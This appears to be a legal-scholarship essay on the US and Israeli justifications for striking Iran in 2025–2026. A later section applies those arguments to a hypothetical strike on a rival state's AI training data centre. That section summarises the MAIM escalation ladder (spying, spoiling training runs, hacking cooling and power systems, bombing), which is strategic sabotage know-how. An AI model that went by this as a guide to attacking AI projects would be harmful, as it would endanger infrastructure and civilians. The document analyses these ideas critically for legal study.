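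That winter Iran's security forces killed thousands of protesters. Trump first threatened to intervene on the protesters' behalf and then demanded a new nuclear deal. On 19 February 2026 he gave Iran 10 to 15 days to agree to one. Nine days later, with talks still under way, the United States and Israel attacked again. Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, where it also hit data centres. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped.

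A ceasefire in April did not hold. American forces bombed Iran's coast on 26 June after drones had hit two merchant ships near the strait, according to the United Nations' summary of a Security Council debate, *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026). The two sides agreed to stop on 28 June, but the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) reported six months into the war that fighting had resumed and that no talks were taking place. In November, Schmitt judged in *The Iran War* (2026) that the United States was losing the war despite winning nearly every engagement.

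### The letter of June 2025

On 27 June, the U.S. Mission to the United Nations (2025) reported the first American strikes, carried out on 22 June, as collective self-defence, which means helping another state to defend itself. The United States therefore did not have to show that Iran had attacked it or was about to, but its case depended on Israel having had the right to attack Iran on 13 June.

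The acting ambassador, Dorothy Shea, therefore had to explain what attack Israel was resisting. She wrote that Iran had waged a campaign of armed attacks on Israel for almost 47 years, directly and through allied armed groups, and had fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at it in 2024. She described Israel's strikes as "the latest stage of this international armed conflict". The last of those missile barrages was eight months old by then, so it would have been hard to present the strikes as a response to it alone. Shea could link the strikes to earlier attacks by treating everything since 1979 as one conflict.

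Shea described the purpose differently, writing that the United States wanted to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop the threat that Iran "obtains and uses a nuclear weapon". Iran had no such weapon, so this aim was preventive, and Shea never called an Iranian attack imminent. She also wrote that the strikes had advanced "vital U.S. interests", wording that fits Hurd's account of how self-defence has widened.

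### The letter of March 2026

The U.S. Mission to the United Nations sent its next letter, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), ten days after the war began, although Article 51 requires states to report immediately. The ambassador, Mike Waltz, again claimed collective defence of Israel, but he now put America's own self-defence first. He called the war the latest stage in the "ongoing international armed conflict" that the June 2025 letter had addressed.

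Shea had used that phrase for the conflict between Iran and Israel, but Waltz used it for a conflict between Iran and the United States. If the United States had already been at war with Iran for years, Waltz did not need to identify a new Iranian attack that would justify going to war.

Waltz did not identify one. His list ran from the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, through the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, to more than 100 attacks on Americans in Syria and Iraq between 2021 and 2024. For the months between the ceasefire of June 2025 and the new war, he wrote only that Iran had greatly expanded its missile production to protect an effort to rebuild its nuclear programme. Those preparations might have made a later attack more dangerous. He mentioned imminence only to argue that any assessment of it should take account of Iran's conduct over decades.

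### Rubinstein's statement of April 2026

On 21 April, the U.S. State Department published the fullest version of the legal case, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), named after the American operation. Reed Rubinstein, who wrote it as Legal Adviser, the post Abram Chayes once held, argued that the conflict with Iran had begun years earlier, or in June 2025 at the latest. He then asked whether it had ended.

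Rubinstein took one test from the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, under which hostilities end when the parties decide to stop and do stop. He took another from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which looks for a general close of military operations lasting enough that their resumption can reasonably be ruled out. He thought the ceasefire of June 2025 failed both tests. The parties had signed no agreement to end hostilities, and all had kept planning for more fighting in case diplomacy failed.

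Most of Rubinstein's case rested on the claim that a state in an ongoing conflict has no duty to keep reassessing whether its use of force is necessary and proportionate, or whether another attack is imminent. He relied on a 2016 speech about the war on Islamic State by Brian Egan, then Legal Adviser. Egan had said that a state which has lawfully begun to fight an armed group need not show that an attack is imminent before every later action, as long as hostilities continue. Rubinstein applied this to a war between states. If he was right, the United States needed a legal ground for force when the conflict began, whenever that was, and did not need another in February 2026.

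He added that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He also argued that even if the government did have to reassess necessity and proportionality, the war would satisfy both. In his view, a state that suffers repeated small attacks may respond with enough force to end the conflict permanently.

Rubinstein nonetheless argued, in a footnote on imminence, that a state cannot be expected to wait until an openly hostile enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch. In practice, he wrote, "the last effective opportunity" to protect a population would come before the enemy obtained the weapon and the means to deliver it.

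The footnote goes further than the contextual reading of imminence that D'Alessandra describes, because it substitutes the enemy's declared hostility for the evidence of a coming attack that this reading still requires. The United States took a stricter view in 1981, when it held that Iraq's capacity to injure or even destroy another state could not by itself justify Israel's raid on Osirak. Rubinstein did not need the footnote for his main argument, but he put the idea on record for later governments to cite, and he worded it to cover any "rogue regime" as well as Iran.

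### What the leaders said

The political leaders gave several other reasons. The Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen compared some of them in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). In his first remarks, Trump focused on Iran's record since 1979, but he later said Iran had been "going to attack first". Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Israel might have attacked alone and Iran would then have retaliated against American troops, but he soon withdrew this explanation. The White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

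Al-Monitor (2026) reports that at the Security Council on 28 February, Waltz appealed to the principle that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, and Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, said that Israel had acted "out of necessity". Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* quotes Israel's defence minister calling the strikes preemptive and its prime minister speaking of removing an existential threat.

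These claims need different evidence. If Iran had been going to attack first, the legal case would be anticipatory self-defence. But members of Congress who had seen the intelligence said it contained no evidence of an imminent threat, and the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center wrote in his resignation letter of 17 March that Iran had posed none.

Rubio's reason is flawed because the danger he described would have resulted from an ally's own attack. If a government could rely on such a danger, it could always create one by letting its ally attack first. The German law professor Matthias Herdegen was more sympathetic and thought the fear of retaliation gave some support to an American claim of self-defence.

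The continuing-conflict argument suited the government partly because it required no proof of any of this. If the earlier war had never ended, it hardly mattered which leader had given the right reason for fighting in February.

### A war that never ended

Critics answered that Rubinstein had confused the law on starting a war with the law on fighting one. Brian Finucane, who helped draft Article 51 letters when he worked for the American government, made this objection to Waltz's letter in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). He developed it in a reply to Rubinstein, *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), also in Just Security.

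Lawyers ask whether an armed conflict exists in order to know whether the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners and civilians. They set the threshold very low so that protection starts early, and the capture of a single soldier can be enough. A different body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force at all. If an existing conflict removed the need to justify new force, a government could start a full-scale war because its enemy was holding one prisoner. Finucane's other example is Russia, which had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014. Nobody thinks this made its 2022 invasion lawful. He also pointed out that the Red Cross, from which Rubinstein borrowed a test, deliberately avoids the question of who may go to war.

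The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein would have been a stronger authority for Rubinstein to cite than Egan's speech. Dinstein held that a state fighting a war of self-defence may continue until its enemy no longer poses a serious military threat, without meeting the condition of necessity again. But his theory does not help a state that cannot show that its war began as self-defence. Egan's speech supports Rubinstein less than he claimed, because Egan mentioned only imminence, and only in fighting armed groups. According to an American policy paper of the same year, necessity and proportionality still apply during a conflict when force could affect the rights of other states.

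The American government had also contradicted Rubinstein's claim that no party declared an end to hostilities in 2025. Trump had announced an "Official END" to the war that June, his defence secretary had said the strikes ended it, and in October the State Department had listed it among the wars that Trump had ended. Rubinstein's claim also raised a problem under American law, because a 1973 statute gives a president 60 days to withdraw forces from hostilities that Congress has not authorized. If the war had been going on since June 2025, that period had run out long before February 2026.

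It is also unclear who began the conflict. Iran's missile barrages of 2024 look like the best candidates for an armed attack on Israel, but Finucane notes that the April barrage followed an Israeli strike that killed Iranian officials in Damascus, and that Iran justified the October one by citing Israeli attacks in Tehran and Lebanon. Groups that Iran supported also carried out attacks, but the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that supplying such groups with weapons or logistical help is not itself an armed attack. Rubinstein gave several possible dates for the start of the conflict, so he did not have to say which side had struck first.

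The best defence of the continuing-conflict argument came from Kenneth Watkin, formerly the chief lawyer of the Canadian armed forces, in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He argued that a ceasefire only suspends a war, and that lawyers who judge each exchange of fire separately miss the pattern of hostilities between Iran and the United States since 2019. He also argued that Iran was involved deeply enough in its allies' attacks to be responsible for them. This is a fair reply to the claim that an eight-month lull must have ended the conflict.

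But Watkin agreed with Rubinstein only in part. He thought the theory most likely to win support is one under which necessity and proportionality apply throughout a war, and that the American case was most open to challenge on those two conditions because the government's reasons were unclear and kept changing. He also asked what had changed since Trump declared the nuclear threat obliterated. Israel had been more careful in its legal paper on the 2025 strikes, denying that it had to meet the two conditions again during an existing conflict but arguing at length that it had met them.

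Necessity was hard to show in February 2026. Shortly before the attack on Iran, Omani mediators said that technical talks would continue the following week. Even a complete failure of those talks would not have established necessity, because they concerned Iran's nuclear programme rather than an imminent Iranian attack.

Iran could also use the continuing-conflict argument. If a state at war never has to reassess whether it needs to fight, Iran could resume firing after any pause and call it defence. When the Security Council met after the exchanges of June 2026, Iran's representative described its strikes as defensive measures, and Russia's representative supported Iran's right to self-defence. Rubinstein could reply that only a state whose first use of force was lawful may rely on the argument. That would be correct, but he would then have to show who started the conflict.

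### Why Schmitt's answer changed

Michael Schmitt, an American specialist on the law of war, had been more open than most to Israel's case in 2025. Three days after Israel's first strikes, he examined them in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025) using a test he had proposed in 2003. Under it, a state may strike first only if its enemy is able to attack and has irrevocably committed itself to doing so, and the state will soon be unable to defend itself effectively.

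On intent, Schmitt thought it reasonable for Israel to believe Iranian leaders who had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and for Iran to bear the risk that its threats were misunderstood. On capability, he accepted that Iran had no bomb, and American intelligence had reported in March that it was not building one. But inspectors could no longer rule out a weapons programme, and Schmitt was willing to count a weapon that Iran might soon acquire and hide underground as part of its capability.

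He had the most difficulty with whether the attack came in Israel's last window of opportunity, because talks were due two days later. He concluded that the claim of lawful self-defence was "colorable" (roughly, arguable), but so was the opposite claim. He rejected the continuing-conflict argument. He agreed that Israel and Iran had long been in an armed conflict, but thought Israel needed a new justification when it turned to nuclear targets after a lull.

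A week before the 2026 war, Schmitt and two other lawyers, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman, considered a new attack in Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026). This time they found that Israel could not make even a colorable claim. The June strikes had badly damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and negotiations were under way. Israel and the United States had also shown that they could hit Iran again almost at will, so they had no reason to fear losing their chance.

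Shany and Cohen's views shifted similarly. Writing for the Israel Democracy Institute in June 2025, when Israel had not yet offered a clear legal argument, they suggested that its strikes could be a new phase in an ongoing war. By March 2026 they thought this argument was harder to maintain, because the ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting and the nuclear threat was less immediate.

Schmitt's two answers count against the view that the law supports both sides equally well, because he applied much the same test and reached a different result when the facts changed. His 2025 answer alone is better evidence for indeterminacy, because he could not say which side was right even though the test was generous to Israel. Another lawyer, Marko Milanovic, thought that even the broadest plausible version of the test ruled out the 2025 strikes, because there was little evidence that Iran had decided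 to use a bomb it did not yet have.

### How governments and scholars responded

Governments' responses to the war of 2026 fell into three rough groups:

- Some supported the attack. Canada and Australia used almost the same words to back the United States in preventing Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, and Ukraine and Albania were also supportive. Belgium's foreign minister said that the operation did not comply with the law but was justified for global security.
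- Others declined to judge its legality. Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that they had not taken part. Japan, New Zealand and the Netherlands sympathised with the attackers' aims, and the Dutch foreign minister said that international law was not the only framework to apply.
- A third group condemned it or called it unlawful. Russia and China were the most predictable members. Spain spoke out first within the European Union, and Italy later joined it in rejecting the operation's legality. Norway also stressed that the war was illegal. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

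Some governments moved between groups. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, later called the operation "inconsistent with international law". President Macron of France said it fell outside the law, although he held Iran mainly responsible for the war.

Most members of the UN Security Council did not explicitly condemn the attackers at the emergency meeting of 28 February, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). The UN secretary-general did say the strikes broke international law, according to Lederer and Amiri. In March the Council condemned Iran's retaliation against its neighbours but, as Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) points out, said nothing about the bombing that had provoked it.

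The contrast with 1981, when all fifteen Security Council members condemned the raid on Osirak, can mislead because the circumstances were different. The United States did not carry out that raid and was free to vote against it, whereas in 2026 it could veto any criticism of its own war. In 2026, Iran had also just killed thousands of its own people and fired at states that had not attacked it.

ECFR's *War over law* (2026), from a European foreign-policy institute, observed two weeks into the war that no European leader had argued that it was lawful. Those who defended the attack spoke instead about the Iranian regime or the danger of an Iranian bomb. A lawyer who wanted to cite their reactions as state practice in favour of preventive force would find plenty of approval but very little belief that the law permitted the attack.

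The German parliament's research service collected published legal views in *Rechtsansichten hinsichtlich der US-amerikanischen und israelischen Militärangriffe gegen den Iran* (2026). It reported that the prevailing opinion among scholars considered the attacks of both 2025 and 2026 unlawful. In an open letter reproduced in CPNN's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), more than 100 specialists said that the strikes of February 2026 clearly violated the UN Charter.

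Among the dissenters, Zipperstein and Tucker defended Israel's 2025 strikes in JUSTICE (2026), a magazine for Jewish lawyers. They argued that Israel could strike at any time if it was already at war with Iran, and that if the strikes began a new war, they were lawful self-defense against an imminent threat.

Matthias Friehe, one of the German scholars in the Bundestag's collection, argued that the drafters of Article 51 signed the Charter weeks before Hiroshima and could not have had nuclear weapons in mind. He treated the risk of an attack as the harm it would do multiplied by its probability, so that a state facing greater harm may act on a smaller chance. On this reasoning, if a conventional missile would kill 20 people and a nuclear one 200,000, a 50 per cent chance of the first attack counts the same as a 1 in 20,000 chance of the second. If the harm is great enough, almost any probability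 justifies a strike, and the attack no longer has to be imminent. Friehe recognised this problem and required concrete signs of hostility, which he found in Iran's calls for Israel's destruction and its support for armed groups. That requirement limits who may be attacked, but it does not raise the probability needed to justify a strike.

### "Illegal but legitimate" and self-preservation

Shany and Cohen wanted to explain why so many governments tolerated an attack that nearly all lawyers considered illegal. Fear of Trump was part of the answer, but they doubted it was the whole answer and offered two other explanations.

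One explanation is that governments regarded the war as "illegal but legitimate", a phrase that came out of the Kosovo war. On this reading, Iran's rulers had lost the standing that usually protects a government by massacring protesters and threatening neighbouring states. Other states therefore judged the attack by its aims, and were content that the attackers at least used the language of self-defence.

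The other explanation is a self-preservation claim. Before 1945, many lawyers thought a state's right to survive came before its legal duties. Shany and Cohen suggest that this idea never quite disappeared and that Israel was acting on it, at least implicitly. Iran had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and the Security Council had not removed the threat. International lawyers told Israel to wait until an attack was imminent, which might be too late. Shany and Cohen think any government could abuse a right of self-preservation, and they would prefer that the world deal with such threats earlier. But they also want lawyers to offer threatened states practical solutions as well as lectures.

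Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton replied three days later in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026). They agreed that states sometimes change customary law by breaking it, but said that a state doing so must propose a new rule that other states may also use. The United States and Israel had proposed no such rule. The two states had not asked for the Security Council's approval, and Dannenbaum and Hamilton thought they could not have won the nine votes they needed even without a veto. They had not gone to the General Assembly either, which can recommend action when the Council is deadlocked. Dannenbaum and Hamilton believed the two states wanted an exemption from the existing rule rather than a better rule for everyone.

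Dannenbaum and Hamilton's reply is convincing about how the war began. The Kosovo precedent also fits badly, because neither government presented the campaign as a rescue of Iranian civilians or conducted it as one. The reply is weaker on how other states reacted. They attribute the mild reactions to fear of Trump or hope for a good outcome, but hope for a good outcome is close to what Shany and Cohen mean by legitimacy.

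Rubinstein's footnote, which appeared six weeks later, also complicates the claim that the attackers had no general rule in mind. It offers a rule that any state could in theory invoke by saying that it faced a declared enemy seeking a nuclear weapon. But Rubinstein wrote of rogue regimes, and he would hardly have accepted Iran calling Israel one. The right question is still Dannenbaum and Hamilton's, whether the attackers would accept the rule if someone used it against them.

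### What the war means for the critics

Koskenniemi could point to how easily the government's lawyers produced arguments. They found a justification in 2025 and kept using it after the facts supporting it changed. Zipperstein and Tucker's defence would have worked whether the war was old or new. But the same lawyers gave up the argument from imminence. Rubinstein disowned it two months after his president had made it, and he would have had no reason to do so if it had been as good as any other. Koskenniemi could also argue that scholars nearly agreed because their profession is biased against unilateral force. That bias may partly explain the agreement, but it does not explain why Schmitt, Shany and Cohen, who had been readier than most of their colleagues to justify the 2025 attack, found the 2026 attack harder to defend.

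Much of what governments did fits Goldsmith and Posner's theory. The war went ahead, and governments' responses often followed their alliances and fears. In June 2025, Saudi Arabia condemned Israel's strikes on Iran but expressed only "deep concern" when the United States bombed the same nuclear programme days later (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some of the states that condemned the 2026 attack on Iran had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the war under international law would have little effect.

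Spain and Britain are harder cases for the critics. Spain restricted its military cooperation with the United States, and Trump threatened it with sanctions for its position. Britain at first refused to let American bombers use its bases. Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman had argued that the law required it to refuse, because a state that knowingly helps another commit aggression is also responsible. The law was not the only reason for the refusal, since the prime minister, Keir Starmer, also objected that the Americans had no thought-through plan, but a government that cared only about pleasing its strongest ally would have opened the bases on the first day.

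Britain's next step fits Hurd's account better than anything the Americans did. After Iran attacked a British base in Cyprus and several Gulf states, Starmer let American forces use British bases to strike the missile sites responsible. By calling this defensive, the government could assist in part of a war it had refused to join. Some lawyers thought the distinction impossible to maintain, since the same American forces were also carrying out the unlawful attack.

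Legal permission seems to have mattered much less in Washington. D'Alessandra, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, observed that Trump and many officials and legislators appeared to consider international law irrelevant to American conduct. Congress narrowly defeated several attempts to curb the war after debates that focused on the president's powers under American law. Rubinstein published his statement almost two months into the war, too late to influence the decision to start it.

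## Self-defence arguments for striking a rival's AI project

Rubinstein's footnote concerned nuclear weapons, but a government that feared a rival's AI could reuse its wording with few changes. No government appears to have claimed a right to bomb another state's data centre to stop it from training a model, but several writers have published material that a government could use to make that claim.

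### The MAIM proposal

The idea that states might attack one another's AI projects became widely known through *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, rivals would sabotage the project. They also expected fear of sabotage to discourage states from trying. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

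The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone, because the rival's project may make it too strong to resist later. Hendrycks and colleagues described a series of steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the project, for example by spoiling a training run.
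3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it.
4. Bombs or missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They treated bombing as a last resort. Bombing a data centre is plainly force under Article 2(4), so a government that did so without the Security Council's permission would have to claim self-defence.

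Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics who had called MAIM coercive. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, and that no rival could trust it not to use those weapons. Other powers would therefore see the project as an imminent threat to their existence. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that a bid for dominance "can be considered an act of war" and that threatening to sabotage it could be a proportionate response. They compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. "Imminent" and "proportionate" are legal terms, but Hendrycks and Khoja never mention the UN Charter.

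Lawyers have written much less about MAIM than strategists have. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists mapping the legal authorities for responding to hostile acts against AI as a project to be done. Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) suggests one reason for the gap. It argues that the law covers the start and conduct of wars but neglects the military preparations states make in peacetime, and a training run is at most a preparation. The closest thing to a published legal claim is *Article XII* of a draft treaty to ban superintelligence, on the If Anyone Builds It website. It invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify "pre-emptive actions" against projects that try to build superintelligence.

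### A hypothetical strike

Suppose state A learns that state B will start a training run in six weeks. A's analysts expect the run to take four months and to produce a system that can do AI research without people. They believe the system would give B lasting dominance. B says it wants the system for medicine and industry, and it has never threatened to attack A. The data centre also serves B's banks and hospitals. A has its own project, about six months behind B's. A's leaders want to bomb the data centre before the run begins, and they ask their lawyers for the best legal case for a strike.

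The lawyers could argue that this is A's last chance to act, that A and B are already in a conflict, or that A's survival is at stake. Parts of each argument exist in print, and the rest is constructed for this example:

| Argument | Published | Constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Last chance to act | Rubinstein's footnote on Iran; Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that rivals would see an imminent threat; the draft treaty's use of Article 51 | The application of Rubinstein's wording to a training run |
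| Conflict already under way | The American case on Iran | Any application to AI |
| Self-preservation | Acheson's claim about Cuba; Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast that states will justify sabotage this way | The use of the International Court's 1996 opinion to defend a strike on AI |

The replies to A, and the ways B could turn each argument around, are also constructed unless they come from a named writer.

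### The last chance to act

A's lawyers would start from the contextual reading of imminence. They could argue as follows:

1. A state may use force to prevent an imminent armed attack.
2. An attack is imminent when the victim is about to lose its last effective chance to prevent it, even if the attack itself is months away.
3. Once B has trained the model, it can copy it to many sites and use it to defend them, so A's last chance will pass within weeks.
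4. A has offered talks, and B has refused to delay the run.
5. A will destroy one building, at night and after a warning.

Most lawyers would object that A has not shown that an attack is coming. Even the contextual reading, as D'Alessandra describes it, requires evidence of a coming armed attack. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, who discuss sabotage of Chinese data in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, likewise allow self-defence only against an actual or imminent armed attack. A has evidence only of a training run. It would also have to show that the run will work, that success will give B a lead A cannot close, and that B will use that lead to attack.

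If A's analysts put those chances at 60, 50 and 20 per cent, each assuming the one before, the chance of an attack is 6 per cent. These figures would be little better than guesses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects of such systems on international relations are very hard to predict. A could follow Friehe's reasoning about Iran and multiply the probability of an attack by the harm it would do. A 6 per cent chance of losing the whole country would then be more than enough to justify a strike. But Friehe also required concrete signs of hostility, and B has shown none.

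Schmitt's test for striking first does not help A much more. B cannot attack with a model it has not yet built, and it has committed itself to training the model, not to using it against A. Only the part about a closing window of opportunity favours A.

Hendrycks and Khoja would probably reply that B's present intentions hardly matter, because A cannot know what B will want once nobody can stop it. This is a sensible reason for fear, but using it as a legal argument means treating the ability to attack as if it were an attack, which the United States refused to do when it condemned the raid on Osirak.

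A must also show necessity, and here some strategic objections to MAIM are also legal objections. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. B could increase the size of its training runs gradually, and even if B worked in the open, A might be unable to judge how dangerous B's systems were. Delaney's later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that what counts is the gap between the two states' systems. A would therefore struggle to explain why the month in which it struck was its last chance to act.

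Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their successors without human help. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which leaves rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" the project. This makes MAIM more practical as a strategy but weakens A's legal case. If A will still have months to act after the run begins, it does not need to bomb the data centre beforehand and could use the time to negotiate.

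David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks recursion could take only days or weeks. If he is right, A has a better claim that it cannot wait. But A would then have to strike before learning anything about what the new system could do, so its evidence of an attack would be even weaker.

A would also have to show that milder measures would not work. Delaney mentions that a lagging state might steal the leader's model or stay close enough behind to prevent dominance. Theft is hostile, but less violent than bombing. Delaney also thinks that nuclear deterrence might hold even against superintelligence, which would leave A able to defend itself later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile attacks. By protecting its computers better, B could therefore unintentionally make it more plausible for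 A to claim that only bombing would work.

Even bombing might fail, because B could rebuild or move the training elsewhere. Delaney counts a sabotage campaign as effective if it delays the rival by at least six months. If a strike delayed B by only six months, A could claim within a year that it had another last chance to act.

A might cite Grimal and Pollard's *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), which proposes changing the law to let AI systems authorize force against grave threats that are not yet imminent. But the paper is about AI systems that decide when to strike, rather than AI systems as targets, and Grimal and Pollard call their own position highly provocative.

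A could instead argue that B will lose control of its system. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would give even B's allies good reason to worry. But an accident is not an armed attack. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and the affected governments did not treat it as an attack by the Soviet Union. A might borrow the "unwilling or unable" argument and say that B cannot control what is on its territory. That argument is used against armed groups that have already attacked, whereas B's model does not yet exist.

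B could use the last-chance argument against A almost unchanged. If A's bombs set B back by a year, A would take the lead, and B could say that its own last chance was passing. B might have an even stronger argument before the bombs fell, if it learned that A had armed its bombers and ordered them to take off. B would then face an imminent attack in the ordinary sense, and many lawyers would accept its right to strike first.

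### A conflict already under way

A could avoid most questions about the model by adopting the American argument over Iran, that a state already in a conflict needs no new legal justification for a new attack. A would need to point to earlier fighting that B had started. Suppose B's navy sank one of A's patrol boats three years ago, and B's hackers have since broken into A's electricity grid. A's lawyers would describe the strike on the data centre as the latest stage of that conflict and would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

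Finucane's reply to Rubinstein applies here too, because the existence of a conflict does not give A a right to use force in it. Just Security's analysis of Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf also treats the existence of a conflict and the right to use force as separate questions.

The Security Council rejected a similar argument in 1951. Egypt was stopping ships on their way through the Suez Canal to Israel, and claimed the rights of a state at war because Egypt and Israel had signed only an armistice. The Council said in Resolution 95 that, after nearly two and a half years of armistice, neither side could reasonably claim to be an active belligerent. State A could answer that the Council considered that armistice permanent, while A and B have no agreement at all. But A would then have to rely on hacking to show that the conflict continued through the three quiet years, and lawyers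 would not class much of that hacking as force.

On the view that Watkin thought most likely to win support, A's force must also remain necessary and proportionate throughout the conflict. Destroying a data centre would not meet that test as a response to the sinking of a patrol boat unless the centre helps B's navy. If A says its real reason is the model B is developing, it must again argue that the threat is imminent.

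This argument is very weak in the case that strategists discuss most, a clash between the United States and China. The two countries fought in Korea until the war ended with an armistice in 1953, but no serious lawyer would argue that this war still makes a data centre in either country a target. The argument is more useful to states that have fought each other recently, which are more likely to attack each other anyway.

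B could immediately use the same argument. If A and B are in a conflict, B could also bomb A's data centres as a further stage of it. Each government would date the start of the conflict so that its own conduct looked defensive. A would say that B started it by sinking the boat, and B might reply that the boat had opened fire in its waters.

### Self-preservation

Acheson claimed that law does not deal with the survival of states. A's lawyers could hardly argue this in an Article 51 letter, because it would sound like admitting that the strike was illegal. They would rather say that the law itself makes an exception for survival, and their best authority would be the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

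The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The judges found no rule that banned the weapons completely and none that specifically authorized them. They thought using them would generally break the law on how armies fight. But their answer, which passed on a tied vote, left open the extreme case of a state defending its survival.

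A's lawyers would quote the Court's reference to "the fundamental right of every State to survival". They would argue that if the judges could not rule out the use of nuclear weapons by a state whose survival was at stake, they cannot have ruled out a small conventional strike on a data centre.

The full sentence is less helpful to A. The International Court of Justice went on to describe the right to survival as the source of a state's right to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51". The judges also held unanimously that a nuclear threat or attack is unlawful if it violates Article 2(4) and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51. They were unsure whether a state that already had the right to defend itself could use a weapon that would normally break the rules of war. Nobody has attacked A, so its difficulty is showing that it has this right at all, and using a smaller weapon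 does not solve that.

The tied vote is also weaker support than it looks. Three of the seven judges who voted against the answer, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, also voted against the finding that no complete ban existed, so they evidently wanted a stricter answer rather than a wider exception. A also could not argue, as Blum had said of Hiroshima, that technology had overtaken the old rules, because the Court said that the Charter's provisions apply to any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed".

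*Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law* (Dill, 2023) offers A's lawyers a more careful way to make the claim. It distinguishes two ways the law can treat an emergency. In a *subject emergency*, the law treats the threatened state as it would treat a person under attack in the street. She may use force, but only within limits that a court can later enforce. For example, she may not kill 50 bystanders, even if that is the only way to save herself. In a *community emergency*, an entire society and its law may perish. The law then no longer constrains the government, which decides for itself what is necessary, in the hope that the society will survive and return to legal rule.

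Dill finds that international law constrains self-defence in some respects and leaves it to states' own judgment in others. The law does not let a state decide for itself whether an armed attack has occurred, and a court can review the question. The rules on how armies fight also remain binding, even where they make an effective defence impossible. But after an armed attack, states in practice choose the aims of their defence, judge for themselves whether it is proportionate, and decide when it ends. She thinks letting states choose the aims and the end is justified, because it helps states at war return to the law. She objects to letting them judge proportionality, because this could allow a war to escalate until it endangered everyone else.

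A would want its situation to count as a community emergency from the start, so that it could decide for itself that B's training run threatened its survival. On Dill's account, a state gets this freedom only after an armed attack. She holds that a threat to a state's survival must be armed and must endanger both the lives of many of its people and the character of their community. She finds it hard to imagine such a threat being too slight to count as an armed attack. Superintelligence might endanger a state without any armed threat, but her definition excludes that case.

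Dill's account also explains why A would want other states to call the training run an act of war. If they accepted it as an armed attack, the law would leave most of the remaining decisions to A. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to move this way. They think states will become more willing to accept sabotage "in the name of self-preservation" as officials grasp the danger, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney note that opinion would have to move a long way, since governments now regard training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. If Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast came true, the law might eventually change too. Until then, A's lawyers could argue that a strike was self-defence, but few others would accept the claim.

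B could make the same claim just as sincerely, believing that A will dominate it unless B finishes the run first. Both governments could be right. A would then have a right to bomb B, and B would have a right to shoot down the bombers and destroy A's project. Other states could join in. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of stopping its rivals in other ways. A rule that entitled all these governments to attack one another would not help anyone decide who was in the right.

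### Threatening a strike

MAIM is supposed to work mainly through deterrence, so A might hope never to strike. But Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as its use. In the 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. It gave the example of threatening force to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". Threatening to destroy a rival's data centre unless it cancels a training run comes close to that example.

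MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence is easier to defend. The Court did not condemn deterrence itself and said that its legality depends on whether the threatened force would be lawful. A nuclear power can say that it would use its weapons only in self-defence after an attack, whereas state A would be threatening to use force in response to a computer project.

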